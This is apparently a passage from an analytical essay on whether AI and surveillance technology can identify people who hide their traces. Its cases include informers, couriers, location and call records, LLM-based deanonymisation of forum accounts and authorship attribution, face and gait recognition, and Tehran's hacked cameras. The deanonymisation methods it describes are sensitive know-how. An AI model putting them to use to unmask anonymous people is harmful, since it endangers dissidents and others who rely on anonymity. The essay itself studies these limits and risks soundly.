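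Leahy (2020), in *British intelligence, the IRA and the Northern Ireland Peace Process*, argues that a military and political stalemate led to peace, and that even penetration this deep does not explain why the IRA gave up its campaign. He thinks that cells in Belfast and Derry, close-knit rural communities and an isolated leadership limited what informers could do. The IRA fired mortars at Downing Street in 1991 and bombed London's Bishopsgate in 1993 and Docklands in 1996. These attacks show that it could still operate, but not how many others informers prevented. The number of Stakeknife's reports doesn't show this either, because the Army left many of them unused.

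Leahy also accepts that informers had significantly penetrated the IRA in parts of east Tyrone and south Down, according to *The Intelligence War Against the IRA*, History Ireland's review of his book. He attributes the decline in violence in Belfast and Derry partly to the cell structure. If he is right, the cells protected the IRA but also reduced what it could do, the trade-off that Enders and Su describe.

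### A large house without a telephone

Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, evaded the United States for nearly ten years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, communicating through couriers. The White House's *Press Briefing by Senior Administration Officials*, given a few hours after American forces killed him in May 2011, describes how the CIA found him.

Prisoners had given the CIA the nickname of a courier whom bin Laden trusted and who might be living with him. The agency didn't learn the man's real name until about 2007, and it took about two more years to find the areas of Pakistan where he and his brother operated. The brothers were so careful that the CIA still couldn't find their home. An official said this care "reinforced our belief that we were on the right track".

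In August 2010 the agency traced them to a compound in Abbottabad. It was about eight times the size of the neighbouring homes and had walls 12 to 18 feet high. The property was worth around $1 million, but it had no telephone or internet connection, and the brothers had no obvious source of wealth. The residents burned their rubbish instead of putting it out for collection as their neighbours did. Analysts then learned that a third family lived there, whose size and make-up matched the relatives they expected to find with bin Laden.

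Having no telephone tells an analyst little where many homes lack one, but it is informative in a kind of house that almost always has one. Suppose a town has 10,000 homes, of which 4,000 have no telephone or internet and 50 are as expensive as this house. If 49 of the expensive homes are connected, only one home is both expensive and unconnected. A poor family on the same street could have lived without a telephone and attracted no attention.

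However, the CIA found the compound by following the courier, not by searching for homes like this. The lack of signals from the house then made analysts more confident about what they had found. To start from the missing signals, they would have needed records on every home in Pakistan and a way to sort innocent oddities from suspicious ones. Even after following the courier there, they had only what the briefing calls a "strong probability" that bin Laden was inside, and they had to consider who else might want such a house.

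The briefing is a government's account of its own success, and officials refused to explain how they had identified the courier. It still shows that the CIA spent years on one nickname because it belonged to a man who might lead to bin Laden. Human analysts would not have given that much attention to a careful person nobody was looking for. Bin Laden's method also cut him off from his organisation. One of a few trusted men had to carry any order he sent, and each journey gave someone a chance to follow the messenger home.

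### Hezbollah's pagers

Hezbollah, an armed movement and political party backed by Iran, began exchanging fire with Israel in October 2023. Israeli strikes soon killed several of its commanders, and its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, blamed mobile phones. He told members looking for the Israeli agent to "look at the phone in your hand" (translated by Stanford CIS, 2024) and at the phones of their wives and children. Ynet's *Carrying a cell-phone could kill you, Hezbollah operatives told* reports that he wanted them to break their phones, bury them or lock them in an iron box.

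The group turned to older technology. *Pagers and drones* (Gebeily and Bassam, 2024), a Reuters report of 9 July, describes the group's use of coded messages, landlines and pagers. A pager that can only receive messages is harder to track than a phone because it sends out no signal.

Ten weeks later, on 17 September, Hezbollah's pagers exploded across Lebanon and Syria. The explosions wounded more than 2,750 people, including fighters and medics, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hezbollah security breach* (2024). A Hezbollah official called it the "biggest security breach" in nearly a year of war. Israel had planted explosives in the devices before Hezbollah handed them out. The pagers sent no signal, but this did not protect their owners because the attack did not depend on locating them.

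It is hard to say how well the switch had worked until then. USIP's *Israeli Cyberattacks Cripple Hezbollah* counts at least 48 senior commanders and more than 430 operatives whose deaths between 8 October 2023 and the day of the explosions had been linked to Israel. Fuad Shukr, one of the most senior, died on 30 July 2024, three weeks after the Reuters report. But these totals do not separate deaths before the switch from deaths after it, and Israel could also have found people through informers, drones or relatives' phones.

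Hezbollah's size made it vulnerable. The National (2024) notes that small cells that pass messages by courier are usually harder for intelligence services to find than large armies. A few people can manage without special equipment, but Hezbollah had thousands of members and had to buy devices in bulk from outside, so a single compromised batch could reach many of them at once.

The exploding pagers also made the people who carried them easier to identify. Few people outside hospitals still used pagers in 2024, so an injury from one was evidence of a connection with Hezbollah, although the explosions also hurt bystanders.

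## Whether AI can identify people from sparse data traces

A pager could identify a member of Hezbollah because so few other people carried one. Records of movements, calls and writing can identify people even without a rare detail, because several ordinary details together may fit only one person. AI has made such combinations much easier to find, especially in text. But most of the people in the tests were not hiding, so the results apply better to ordinary phone and internet users than to a careful courier.

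### Four places and times

The best-known finding, from 2013, is that four points, each an approximate place and time, were enough to single out someone in location data 95 per cent of the time. Creţu, Monti and colleagues recount it in *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time* (2022).

A simple calculation shows why a few location points are enough to identify someone. Suppose a city has ten million phones, and each point, a place and an hour, matches one phone in a hundred. The first point leaves 100,000 phones. If people moved independently of each other, the second would leave 1,000, the third would leave ten, and the fourth would probably leave only the right person's. Real movements overlap more than this, because neighbours take the same trains and use the same shops.

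A bigger population makes less difference than one might expect. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, published in 2021, estimates that four location points, each accurate to about a square kilometre and an hour, would single out 93 per cent of people in a population of 60 million. The estimate is uncertain, though, with a lower bound of only 22 per cent.

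Singling out a record does not reveal whose it is. The record may have a random number instead of a name, so the name has to come from somewhere else. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health*, a 2015 review, describes research on the two phone towers each person used most, which are probably near home and work. If home and work addresses were available, those two towers could identify up to 35 per cent of a network's users. The searcher also has to know beforehand the four points that single out the record, which may be the hardest part when the person is hiding.

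A security service often has an easier task, because phone companies usually know their subscribers' names. If someone carries a phone while leaving leaflets in four districts on four evenings, the service can search location records for a phone that was near all four places at the right times, then get the subscriber's name from the phone company. Schettler and Seewald, who left leaflets around Karl-Marx-Stadt for thirteen months, would have given such a search far more than four places and times to match. But a leaflet found in the morning could have been left at any time that night, so each one rules out fewer phones. If the person leaving the leaflets carries no phone, the search will find either nobody or a stranger who happened to pass all four places.

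### Who calls whom

People who change phones may still be recognisable from whom they call and when. Creţu and colleagues tested this on 35 weeks of records from 43,606 mobile phone subscribers. The records showed who called or texted whom, when, and how long the calls lasted, but not what anyone said. They trained a neural network to turn a week of someone's calls and texts into a profile, with similar profiles for weeks from the same person and dissimilar ones for different people. They then tested whether the network could use one week of a person's records to find that person in records from another period, under a different pseudonym.

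When the network used only the person's own calls and texts, its top match was correct 15 per cent of the time. Adding the calls and texts of the person's contacts raised this to 52 per cent, and the right person was among the top ten matches 77 per cent of the time. Adding data from the contacts' own contacts raised the share of correct top matches only to 57 per cent. A courier who gets a new number but keeps calling the same few friends may therefore be easy to recognise, because the friends' habits have not changed.

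The profiles went out of date slowly, and the network still identified 24 per cent of people after 20 weeks. But this kind of profiling needs a regular pattern to learn from. A week of someone's ordinary calls contains much more information than two calls from a phone that is then thrown away.

Identification methods also do worse as the number of possible people grows. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) studies "correctness", the share of people whom a method identifies correctly. In the simplest case, this is the number of groups the method can tell apart divided by the number of people. Suppose that out of ten people, two have unique descriptions, three share one description and five share another, which makes four groups. Guessing within each group identifies one person correctly on average, so correctness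 is 40 per cent. As the population grows, newcomers are more likely to match a description that somebody already has, so correctness falls.

How fast accuracy falls as the number of candidates grows depends on the kind of trace. By Rocher and colleagues' formula, a method that is right 99 per cent of the time among 100 people and 80 per cent among 1,000 would be right only about 21 per cent of the time among 10,000. They forecast that matching people by direct calls or writing style quickly becomes less accurate beyond 100 to 1,000 candidates, while face recognition loses accuracy much more slowly. A service might therefore use call patterns to search a few hundred suspects, but a search of the whole country would give mostly wrong answers. Location and grocery shopping records may suit larger searches better, since *Expanding the attack surface*, a 2022 paper, found that their accuracy fell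 only slowly as the number of people grew.

### Matching accounts to names

Phone records come in neat columns that software has long been able to compare. Online posts do not, so until recently somebody had to read them. Lermen and colleagues had language models do this work in four steps:

- **Extract:** a model reads someone's posts and summarises the personal details in them, such as job, city and interests.
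- **Search:** software turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar people end up close together, and picks out the nearest candidates.
- **Reason:** a model compares these candidates with the original profile and chooses one or none.
- **Calibrate:** the system scores its confidence in each match and gives a name only if the score is above a threshold.

In their first experiment, the researchers gave a looser version of the task to an AI agent that could search the web. The subjects were 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the profiles beforehand. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly (67 per cent recall at 90 per cent precision), and each attempt cost $1 to $4. In two smaller tests on Reddit, it identified 13 of 25 academics and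 9 of 36 people who had discussed their careers.

Another test, closer to real anonymity, used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent tried to name 33 of the scientists and, as far as the researchers could check by hand, got nine right and two wrong.

The second experiment started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. An older method, adapted from one that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to named reviewers, had 0.1 per cent recall at 99 per cent precision. Searching the summaries raised recall to 4.4 per cent, and adding the reasoning step raised it to 45.1 per cent. Another passage of the paper gives 33.0 per cent for the same precision and number of candidates. With either figure, most of the gain came from the reasoning step, which compares a short list of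 likely people, a task that used to take an analyst's time.

The software matched a much smaller share of accounts when it had less information. In a third experiment, the researchers used posts by 9,781 Reddit users who had posted in a general film forum and in more specialised ones. They treated each user's posts in the two places as separate accounts and gave the software only the user's opinions about films. Recall at 99 per cent precision was 2.8 per cent. At 90 per cent precision, recall ranged from 3.1 per cent for users who had mentioned only one film in both places to 48.1 per cent for those who had mentioned ten or more.

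The Hacker News users were also much easier to find than a careful dissident would be. Someone who links a forum account to a CV is not trying to hide, and probably mentions the same employers, cities and skills in both places. Most of those details remain after the name is removed. A dissident may avoid such details, or have no public profile to match. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall may therefore be too high. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over better to real cases, because a cautious system can return no match.

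At 90 per cent precision, the method's recall fell only gradually as the number of candidates grew, from 68 per cent with 1,000 candidates to 55 per cent with 89,000. Extrapolating that trend gives a recall of about 45 per cent with a million candidates and 27 per cent with 100 million.

Most of these tests guaranteed that the right person was among the candidates. In a real search, many accounts would have no match at all. The paper gives precision in that case as

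*πT* ÷ (*πT* + *πM* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

where *π* is the share of accounts that have a match. *T* is the share of those accounts that the system matches correctly, and *M* the share that it matches wrongly. *F* is the share of accounts without a match for which it names someone anyway.

Lermen and colleagues calculate that the system would still have at least 9 per cent recall at 90 per cent precision if only one account in 10,000 had a match. That requires *F*, the share of accounts without a match for which the system wrongly names someone, to be no more than about one in a million. But they tested only about 5,000 such accounts. Even if the system had correctly named no one for all of them, *F* could plausibly be as high as six in 10,000, which would cut precision to about 1.5 per cent. The test shows that the system can be very cautious, but it was too small to show that a service could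 rely on it to find one dissident among 10,000 accounts.

### One unsigned text

A leaflet or an anonymous essay provides much less text to compare than a posting history. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave AI models a single text and asked who had written it. The models could not search the web and had no list of suspects or writing samples to compare, so they had to rely on what they had learned about writers during training.

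The main test used 15,136 reviews of research papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor their writers' names had been public. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, named the right reviewer for 55 per cent of the reviews. It also named the account behind 31 per cent of recent Reddit comments, almost twice as many as Claude Opus 5.5, which came out less than two months earlier.

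Success depended heavily on how familiar the model already was with the writer. On Reddit, Fable 5.2 identified 69 per cent of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, but only 2 per cent by people who had not posted there. The researchers also asked the model how familiar it was with each conference reviewer. It had identified 76 per cent of reviews by the people it was most familiar with and none by those it was unfamiliar with. More reasoning helped most with writers who were slightly familiar to it.

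Fable 5.2 also did better with longer stories, identifying the writer in 14 per cent of those under 500 words and 43 per cent of those over 4,000, though each group had only about 30 stories. It used what people wrote about as well as how they wrote. Desai and colleagues found that public reviews were much easier to attribute when the reviewer cited their own work.

On this evidence, a one-page leaflet by someone who has never published anything is still very hard to attribute from its wording alone. The *Chronicle*'s first editor, Natalya Gorbanevskaya, would have been at greater risk because she was a poet and translator, though the *Chronicle*'s dry style might have helped her a little. When Desai and colleagues had Google's Gemini 4 Argon rewrite private reviews to disguise their authors, the accuracy of both Opus 5.5 and Argon fell from about 41 to about 15 per cent. But Opus 5.5 still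 identified most of the fiction writers whose work was most familiar to it, even after Argon had rewritten their stories.

Rocher and colleagues predicted that writing style could identify only a few unusual writers among all of a country's internet users. The newer results don't refute this, because the models did well mainly on writers whose work was in their training data. But that data includes huge amounts of online writing, so those writers now include many people who are not famous.

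A security service could also start with a list of suspects. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the names of 3,672 possible reviewers, its accuracy on a sample of the conference reviews rose from 55 to 76 per cent. A service could also collect samples of each suspect's writing, including letters and work emails that no public model has seen. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) combined a language model with measurements of writing style and attributed news articles most accurately when it added a database. But journalists publish a lot under their own names, which makes them easier to identify than most leaflet writers.

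A model that recognises a writer can sometimes imitate that writer too. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only the username and forum of particular Reddit accounts and asked it to write comments in their style. The model later attributed at least one of its two imitations to the real user for 45 per cent of the accounts that were highly familiar to it and that it had identified from real comments. The Polish secret police had to write their fake interview with Kornel Morawiecki themselves. A modern security service could produce such forgeries much faster, and a court that trusted software to identify authors might accept them as genuine.

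### The missing members of a group

Once a service knows some of a group's members, it can try to work out who else is connected to whom. Boudourides tested this in *Missing Links in Public Email and Covert Networks* (2026) on six real networks, five behind terrorist attacks and one London gang. He hid 30 per cent of the known connections at random and had software rank pairs of people by how likely they were to be connected. One simple method scores a pair higher the more contacts they share, and gives more weight to shared contacts who know few other people.

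The score in the table is the chance that this method ranks a hidden link above a pair with no link. Guessing would score 0.5. A triangle is three people who are all connected to each other.

| Network | People | Links | Triangles per link | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg cell, 2001 | 12 | 23 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Bali bombing, 2002 | 15 | 24 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Bali bombing, 2005 | 9 | 15 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
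| London gang, 2005–2009 | 50 | 85 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Australian embassy bombing, 2004 | 10 | 15 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Christmas Eve bombings, 2000 | 14 | 16 | 0.31 | 0.58 |

The method did best in networks where members' contacts also knew each other. It did little better than guessing in the network behind the Christmas Eve bombings, where this was rare. Six networks are too few to prove a rule, but the pattern fits the theory that a group is safer if one member's contacts do not all know each other.

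Even a fairly good score can leave many false leads to check. Of the 1,225 possible pairs in the London gang, 1,140 had no link. With a score of 0.69, about 350 of the unlinked pairs would rank above a typical hidden link. In the nine-person Bali network, only about two would.

The test also assumed that the investigators already knew every member. *In the Shadow of Silence* calls the problem of people who are missing entirely from the data "intractable", and this problem matters most to someone the police have never heard of. The gaps in real investigations are also not random. Police may record many connections for the suspects they watch most closely and few for everyone else, so software trained on their files may learn to identify the people who interested the police rather than those who mattered in the group.

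### When a silent phone means something

Leaving a phone at home keeps a journey out of its location record. If few other people have the same gap in their records, the gap may itself be a clue, as the lack of a telephone was at bin Laden's compound.

Suppose six people meet every Thursday evening in a city with a million phones, and all six switch their phones off. If 2 per cent of phones are off on any given evening for innocent reasons, one meeting gives the security service about 20,000 possible suspects. If those other phones were off purely at random each week, almost nobody outside the group would have a phone off on five Thursdays in a row, and the six would stand out.

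But suppose 1,000 other people also habitually switch off their phones every Thursday evening, because they sleep before a night shift, worship or sing in a choir. However many weeks the service waits, it will have 1,006 names, and only six will be right. Checking who knows whom may not help much, because the members of a choir also know each other and switch off their phones at the same time.

Leaving a phone on at home creates a record that suggests its owner stayed in. That looks ordinary unless another trace, such as a card payment or a camera image, puts the owner somewhere else. It may also look odd if the owner normally takes the phone everywhere. A person who has never owned a phone has no routine to break, but stands out more in a country where nearly everybody has one.

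Human investigators tend to overlook missing traces as evidence. *In the Shadow of Silence* cites an experiment in which people remembered the presence of fingerprints, and used it to judge a case, more readily than their absence. Software can count absences as easily as sightings, so people who go silent may lose some of the protection they used to have. But it needs nearly complete records to do so, and it may be unable to tell deliberate silence from a flat battery. The location and call studies used records from people who had their phones with them, so they cannot show how often a search for silent phones would succeed.

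### Combining weak clues

Four places and times, a week of calls or one text by a prolific writer can be enough to identify someone who is in the data. A service with less may still succeed by combining different kinds of trace. Suppose phone records show that 40 people visited the apartment block on the evening when the woman left her leaflet. If comparing the leaflet with their writing rules out 36 of them, and card records show that only one of the remaining four had recently bought typing paper, the service has a suspect.

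If the woman had left her phone at home, she would not have been among the 40. The same search could still single out someone else who writes a little like her and buys typing paper, and that person would look just as guilty unless a further check cleared them. None of the studies here tested such a combination of traces on people who were trying to leave few of them, so they cannot show how often it would lead to the right person.

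## Whether AI can follow people through physical traces

The woman who leaves her phone at home still has to walk to the apartment block, and cameras may record her face and the way she walks. The leaflet leaves traces too, as do the car if she drives and the friend if she brings one. A face isn't registered to a name as a subscriber's phone number is, so software has to recognise it by comparing it with an earlier picture.

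### Faces in the street

According to POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, face recognition software finds a face in an image, turns its features into a numerical template, and scores how similar the template is to others in a database. This is very reliable in good conditions. When NIST, the US standards institute, simulated airport boarding in 2021, the seven best systems recognised at least 99.5 per cent of passengers from a single stored photograph. However, boarding passengers stop in front of a camera, unlike people in the street.

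The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used police video of 401 volunteers walking repeatedly past cameras in busy London streets. With a watchlist of 18,000 faces, the software recognised volunteers on the list 89 per cent of the time. It raised a false alert for about one in 5,700 passers-by who were not on it. The recognition rate ranged from 84 per cent on one day in Oxford Street to 93 per cent on another day at Piccadilly Circus.

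The volunteers were not hiding, though. The organisers asked them to walk normally and not to look down at their phones, and every day of filming was sunny. The false-alert rate is also based on only three volunteers, who each set off a false alert when the testers used a list of 180,000 faces. The testers then scaled the result down.

Police results look even better. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the head of the London force says that more than three million faces passed its cameras in a year, with only 12 false alerts. POST reports that 2,067 of the force's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct, a precision of 99.5 per cent. Neither figure measures recall, because the police don't know how many wanted people walked past without setting off an alert.

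Face recognition works much less well on footage from ordinary security cameras than on footage from cameras that police have set up for it. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) reports that, on a set of difficult surveillance videos, software choosing among 202 people was right on its first guess 62.0 per cent of the time. After the testers added 10,000 strangers to the database, this fell to 48.4 per cent. The drop is modest for a database fifty times larger, which fits what Rocher and colleagues forecast for faces. But accuracy was low even with 202 people. Many frames contained so little facial detail that the software had to rely on features such as beards and hair colour, which many people share.

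*A Lightweight Face Quality Assessment Framework to Improve Face Verification Performance* (2025) lists side views, masks and compressed, low-resolution video as causes of face-recognition errors. It proposes software that discards poor frames before comparing faces. This should reduce false matches, but a person who appears only in poor frames then escapes recognition. Other researchers try to repair the image. *CVBL-CCTV-Face Dataset for Real-World Face Enhancement and Recognition in Surveillance* (2026) got its best results by artificially degrading sharp pictures and training models on them, but found that models still fail on the less predictable faults of real footage. Repair software also fills in missing details with estimates, so making a face clearer does not always make it more accurate.

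A low success rate at each camera matters less in a city with many cameras, because the service needs only one good frame to recognise someone. Suppose a mask and bad angles cut the chance of recognition to 30 per cent per camera. If every camera were an independent attempt, the chance of at least one recognition across ten cameras would be 97 per cent. The true figure would be lower, because the person wears the mask past every camera and the attempts aren't independent.

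Software can also search video without recognising anybody's face. The Irish Times' *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026), a Financial Times report, describes tools that let intelligence officers type what they are looking for, such as two men handing over a bag or a person who has changed clothes several times in a day. Changing jackets helped the Beijing protester Zhang lose the officers following him. With such a tool, police could have found him by searching for that change, if cameras had filmed him before and after it. The descriptions of these tools come from officials who use them and companies that sell them, and they gave no error rates.

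### Gait, cars and Wi-Fi

Gait recognition reduces a walking person to a series of outlines or joint positions, then compares posture, stride and rhythm. It can work from behind, or at a distance where the face is only a few pixels wide. *OpenGait*, a 2023 comparison by Fan and colleagues, shows how much accuracy depends on conditions. Their system picked the right person for about 98 per cent of ordinary walks in a laboratory dataset, but for 77 per cent when people wore a coat and 65 per cent in footage from supermarket cameras. Later systems have narrowed the gap.

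The best-known attempt to use gait in a real search failed. The Irish Times reports that Israel and its allies used gait analysis during the war in Gaza to look for Yahya Sinwar, the leader of Hamas, who had a long stride. Israeli soldiers killed him in October 2024 in what the military called a chance encounter. A drone filmed his last moments, but he wasn't recognised because he was wearing goggles and had wrapped a scarf around his head. The search wasn't a fair test of the software because Sinwar spent most of his time in tunnels, so cameras had few chances to film him walking.

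Cars are easier to identify because the law requires them to carry a legible number. A plate reader finds the plate in the image, reads the characters and stores them with the time and place. Some also record the car's make and model. Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran* reports that a security researcher, Matt Brown, found more than 150 readers openly transmitting the plate, make and model of every passing car over the internet. Dirt, glare and steep angles cause misreadings. A plate reader that is right 97 per cent of the time would make 30,000 mistakes per million cars, but software could discard many of them because the misread number would belong to a different make of car.

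A license plate identifies a car's owner, who may not have been in the car. Iran has still used plate records to enforce its hijab rules. According to the news site Noon Post, the authorities sent nearly a million text messages about breaches of the rules in 2023 and fined vehicle owners.

Wi-Fi can reveal people who carry no device. A body absorbs and reflects radio waves, so it changes the signals passing between a router and the devices connected to it, and the change varies with a person's shape and movement. In 2025 researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology reported that they could use these changes to tell 197 volunteers apart with almost no errors, but their software had first learned each volunteer's pattern in the same laboratory. Ordinary buildings could make recognition harder, because several people may be moving at once and the furniture may change position. The method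 might show which of a flat's usual occupants is at home, but it couldn't name a stranger whose pattern it hadn't learned. No police force is publicly known to use it.

### Printed pages and companions

The Stasi could recognise the Karl-Marx-Stadt typewriter by its worn letters. Many colour laser printers are much easier to identify because they add a pattern of tiny, almost invisible yellow dots to each page. The dots encode the printer's serial number, often with the date and time. The Electronic Frontier Foundation decoded one manufacturer's pattern in 2005. Reading the dots requires no AI and, on a clean original, hardly any guesswork. However, not every printer adds them, and a poor copy may lose them.

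But a serial number identifies a machine, and the service still needs a sales record or an office inventory to link it to a person. In 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, mailed a secret report to a news site, which published a copy with the dots still visible. Outsiders read the date and time of printing from them. According to the FBI's sworn statement, investigators identified her more simply. Computer logs showed that six people had printed the report, and only Winner had emailed the news site from her work computer.

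Someone whose own traces are useless to investigators can still be exposed by their companions. The method that linked faces to phones at the Zhengzhou gates can also link people to each other. The Irish Times reports that once the new video tools have identified someone, they can quickly assemble months of that person's activities and reconstruct the routines of the people that person meets. Here too, repeated sightings together are stronger evidence of a link than a single sighting, although neighbours and colleagues are also often seen together. Israel reportedly used this approach against a head of state in Tehran.

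### The Tehran cameras

On 28 February 2026, an Israeli air strike killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, at his compound near Pasteur Street in Tehran. The Irish Times' *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution* (2026), also from the Financial Times, reports that Israel had hacked nearly all the city's traffic cameras years earlier and was sending the encrypted images to servers in Israel. One camera showed where the bodyguards and drivers of senior officials parked their cars. Software used such material to build a file on each guard, with his address, working hours, route to work and the official he usually protected. Any precautions Khamenei took with phones would not have hidden his guards' trips to work from the cameras.

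Israel also used its access to phone networks. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026) explains that Iran had routed its communications through a few central hubs so that it could cut off the internet during unrest. This also let an intruder collect the messages of guards, advisers and relatives from one place. In 2025 Iran restricted guards' use of phones because it suspected that Israel was tracking them. Israeli officials said the restrictions had set them back only temporarily, since guards checked their phones as soon as their shifts ended.

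According to two people who spoke to the Financial Times, the third source was a CIA informant whose information was more concrete than anything from the cameras or phones. *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* (Berman, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the CIA had learned Khamenei would be at the compound that Saturday morning. The tip may have come from the same informant.

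| Source | What it reportedly contributed | What it could not show by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic cameras | The guards' routines and whom they protected; officials' movements on the day | Who was inside a building, or what anyone planned to do next |
| Phone networks | Calls, messages and locations of people around the leaders; signs that the meeting was going ahead | Much about guards while their phones were off |
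| Human sources | Firmer knowledge about the meeting | The daily movements of dozens of guards |

Israel also interfered with about a dozen phone towers near the compound so that anyone calling to warn the guards would get a busy signal. This helped the attack succeed, but it wasn't used to find Khamenei.

AI made the collected data searchable. Raz Zimmt, a former Israeli intelligence officer, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the data had always been available but nobody had been able to process it. People still made the final judgement. In a CNN report carried by ABC15, an Israeli source called the system a "target production machine" and said a team had to validate its recommendations. For a target this important, Israeli military doctrine required two senior officers to confirm his presence independently.

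The operation is weaker evidence about evasion than it first appears, because Khamenei was hardly hiding. Israel had watched him and his closest advisers gather almost every week for much of the previous year. He had two bunkers that Israeli bombs could not reach, but he was above ground on the day of the operation. During the June 2025 war, according to ABC15, he had probably sheltered in a bunker and stopped communicating, and Israel's defence minister said there had been no opportunity to strike him. According to *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026), Israeli sources admitted that the camera and phone feeds would become less useful once fighting began, because bombs disrupt the routines that pattern-of-life analysis depends on. In early March Israel destroyed a building in Qom where it had expected dozens of clerics to meet and choose Khamenei's successor. The clerics had met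 online and were unhurt, although an Israeli official said the aim had only been to stop them from gathering.

Nearly all of this comes from unnamed officials. In the Associated Press report *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent*, Kang and Mednick (2026) confirmed the main points with an intelligence official and a person briefed on the operation. Their details match the Financial Times account so closely that the two reports may share some sources. Israeli officials also have reason to make their reach look total and to credit cameras with information that came from an informant.

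There is better evidence that the cameras were vulnerable to hacking. Hackers have repeatedly broken into Iranian camera systems since 2021, and one group claimed in 2022 to have taken over more than 5,000 cameras around Tehran. In September 2025, an Iranian member of parliament said publicly that Israel controlled all the cameras at the city's intersections. It is much less certain how much the cameras contributed to Khamenei's death.

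### Police use in India, Moscow and Xinjiang

Iran's government had installed those cameras to watch its own citizens, and police elsewhere use similar systems against protesters. In July 2026 students gathered at Jantar Mantar, a protest site in Delhi, over leaked exam papers. Deccan Chronicle's *Police Deploys Facial Recognition System at Jantar Mantar Protest Site* (2026) reports that police placed face recognition units at the entrances and exits and linked them to their database. They also brought a van with cameras on a tall mast. Jain's *Facial Recognition Tool Only Captures Persons Having Criminal Records At Protests* (2026) reports that the police told the Supreme Court the software captured only people with criminal records.

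AsiaOne's *Modi faces challenge from activists over surveillance at India youth protest* (2026) includes a Reuters reporter's account of walking past the van and seeing his own face on a screen inside, with a green box around it and a score beside it. The score doesn't prove that the police identified him or kept his picture. But to pick out people with criminal records, the software has to scan everyone who walks past.

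By October the police were stopping people before they reached the protest. *Guilty Until Proven Peaceful Under India's Preemptive Policing Crackdown* (Sinha, 2026) reports that officers monitored at least 200 WhatsApp, Telegram and Instagram groups and listed about 500 organisers. They phoned people and visited their homes to warn them against travelling, then took organisers off trains and detained them as they got off flights. Police detained more than 5,000 people ahead of the demonstration on 10 October.

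The police also used face recognition cameras at busy points in the city, but it is unclear how many detentions began with a face recognition match. They got the organisers' names from messaging groups, and officers who know a person's name and flight can wait at the gate. There were about ten detentions for every organiser on the list, so most of the people detained can't have been on it.

William Tharien, a student who took part in the summer protests, described a cruder way that police recognised people. He told Inzamam and Kar (2026), in *In Modi's India, somebody is always watching*, that officers at metro stations were picking out students whose bags or style of mask they knew from footage. This is one witness's impression, but if he is right, a mask that hid a student's face from the software could still help an officer recognise the student.

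The Moscow metro has been used in much the same way. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a detained activist. Police found pictures of him on Telegram, worked out who he was and arrested him in the metro a week later. Russia never confirmed how they did this, but the European Court of Human Rights concluded in 2023 that they had used face recognition, partly because nothing else explained how they had found him so quickly. In 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, the Russian rights group OVD-Info collected reports of police stopping activists and journalists in the metro on days when protests seemed likely. Moscow now has nearly 300,000 surveillance cameras, according to The Irish Times.

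Police in Delhi and Moscow mostly looked for people who had already done or said something. In Xinjiang, China, police also used the platform that Barez and colleagues describe to look for people who seemed to be avoiding notice. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the app that officials used with the platform and published the results in 2019. The app listed 36 types of people to investigate, including those who had little to do with their neighbours or often avoided using the front door. The platform also treated very low phone use as suspicious.

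According to a leaked police bulletin from June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps, which they called "education and training", and detained 706 more as criminal suspects. The platform needed many officers to run checkpoints, visit homes and enter much of its data. But where a state has that many officers, leaving a phone at home and slipping out by the back door may itself draw their attention.

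### Known targets and unknown ones

In most of the successes in these cases, the service already knew the target's name or face. A service can put that person's photograph on a watchlist and wait for a camera to capture one clear image. It can also watch relatives, colleagues or guards, as Israel reportedly did in Tehran. Sinwar's case shows that knowing whom to look for is not enough when the target has no visible routine and rarely passes a camera.

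An unknown target is harder to identify, because the service starts with only an event and has to find a name. If a camera filmed everyone who entered the apartment block on the evening the woman left her leaflet, officers would have to compare each stranger's face with a very large database. British police have a database of more than 16.5 million facial records, and the British passport database holds pictures of over 45 million people.

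False matches become more common as a database grows. The National Physical Laboratory assumes that they rise in proportion to the number of faces, as long as they remain rare. If its per-face rate for a database of 18,000 also applied to one of 18 million, the software would wrongly match about one in six people who were not in the database. The police could avoid this by setting a higher threshold for a match, but the software would then miss more of the people who are in it.

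The error rate also varies by race. In *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias*, Quinn reports tests of the software that British police use to search their national database. When the person searched for was not in the database, the software still returned a match for 5.5 per cent of Black people and 4.0 per cent of Asian people, but only 0.04 per cent of white people.

Even with perfect recognition, a camera at the front door would only show officers who had entered the building. If 60 people came in that evening, the software could identify all 60, and officers would still not know which of them had left the leaflet. A camera on the stairs could show who did.

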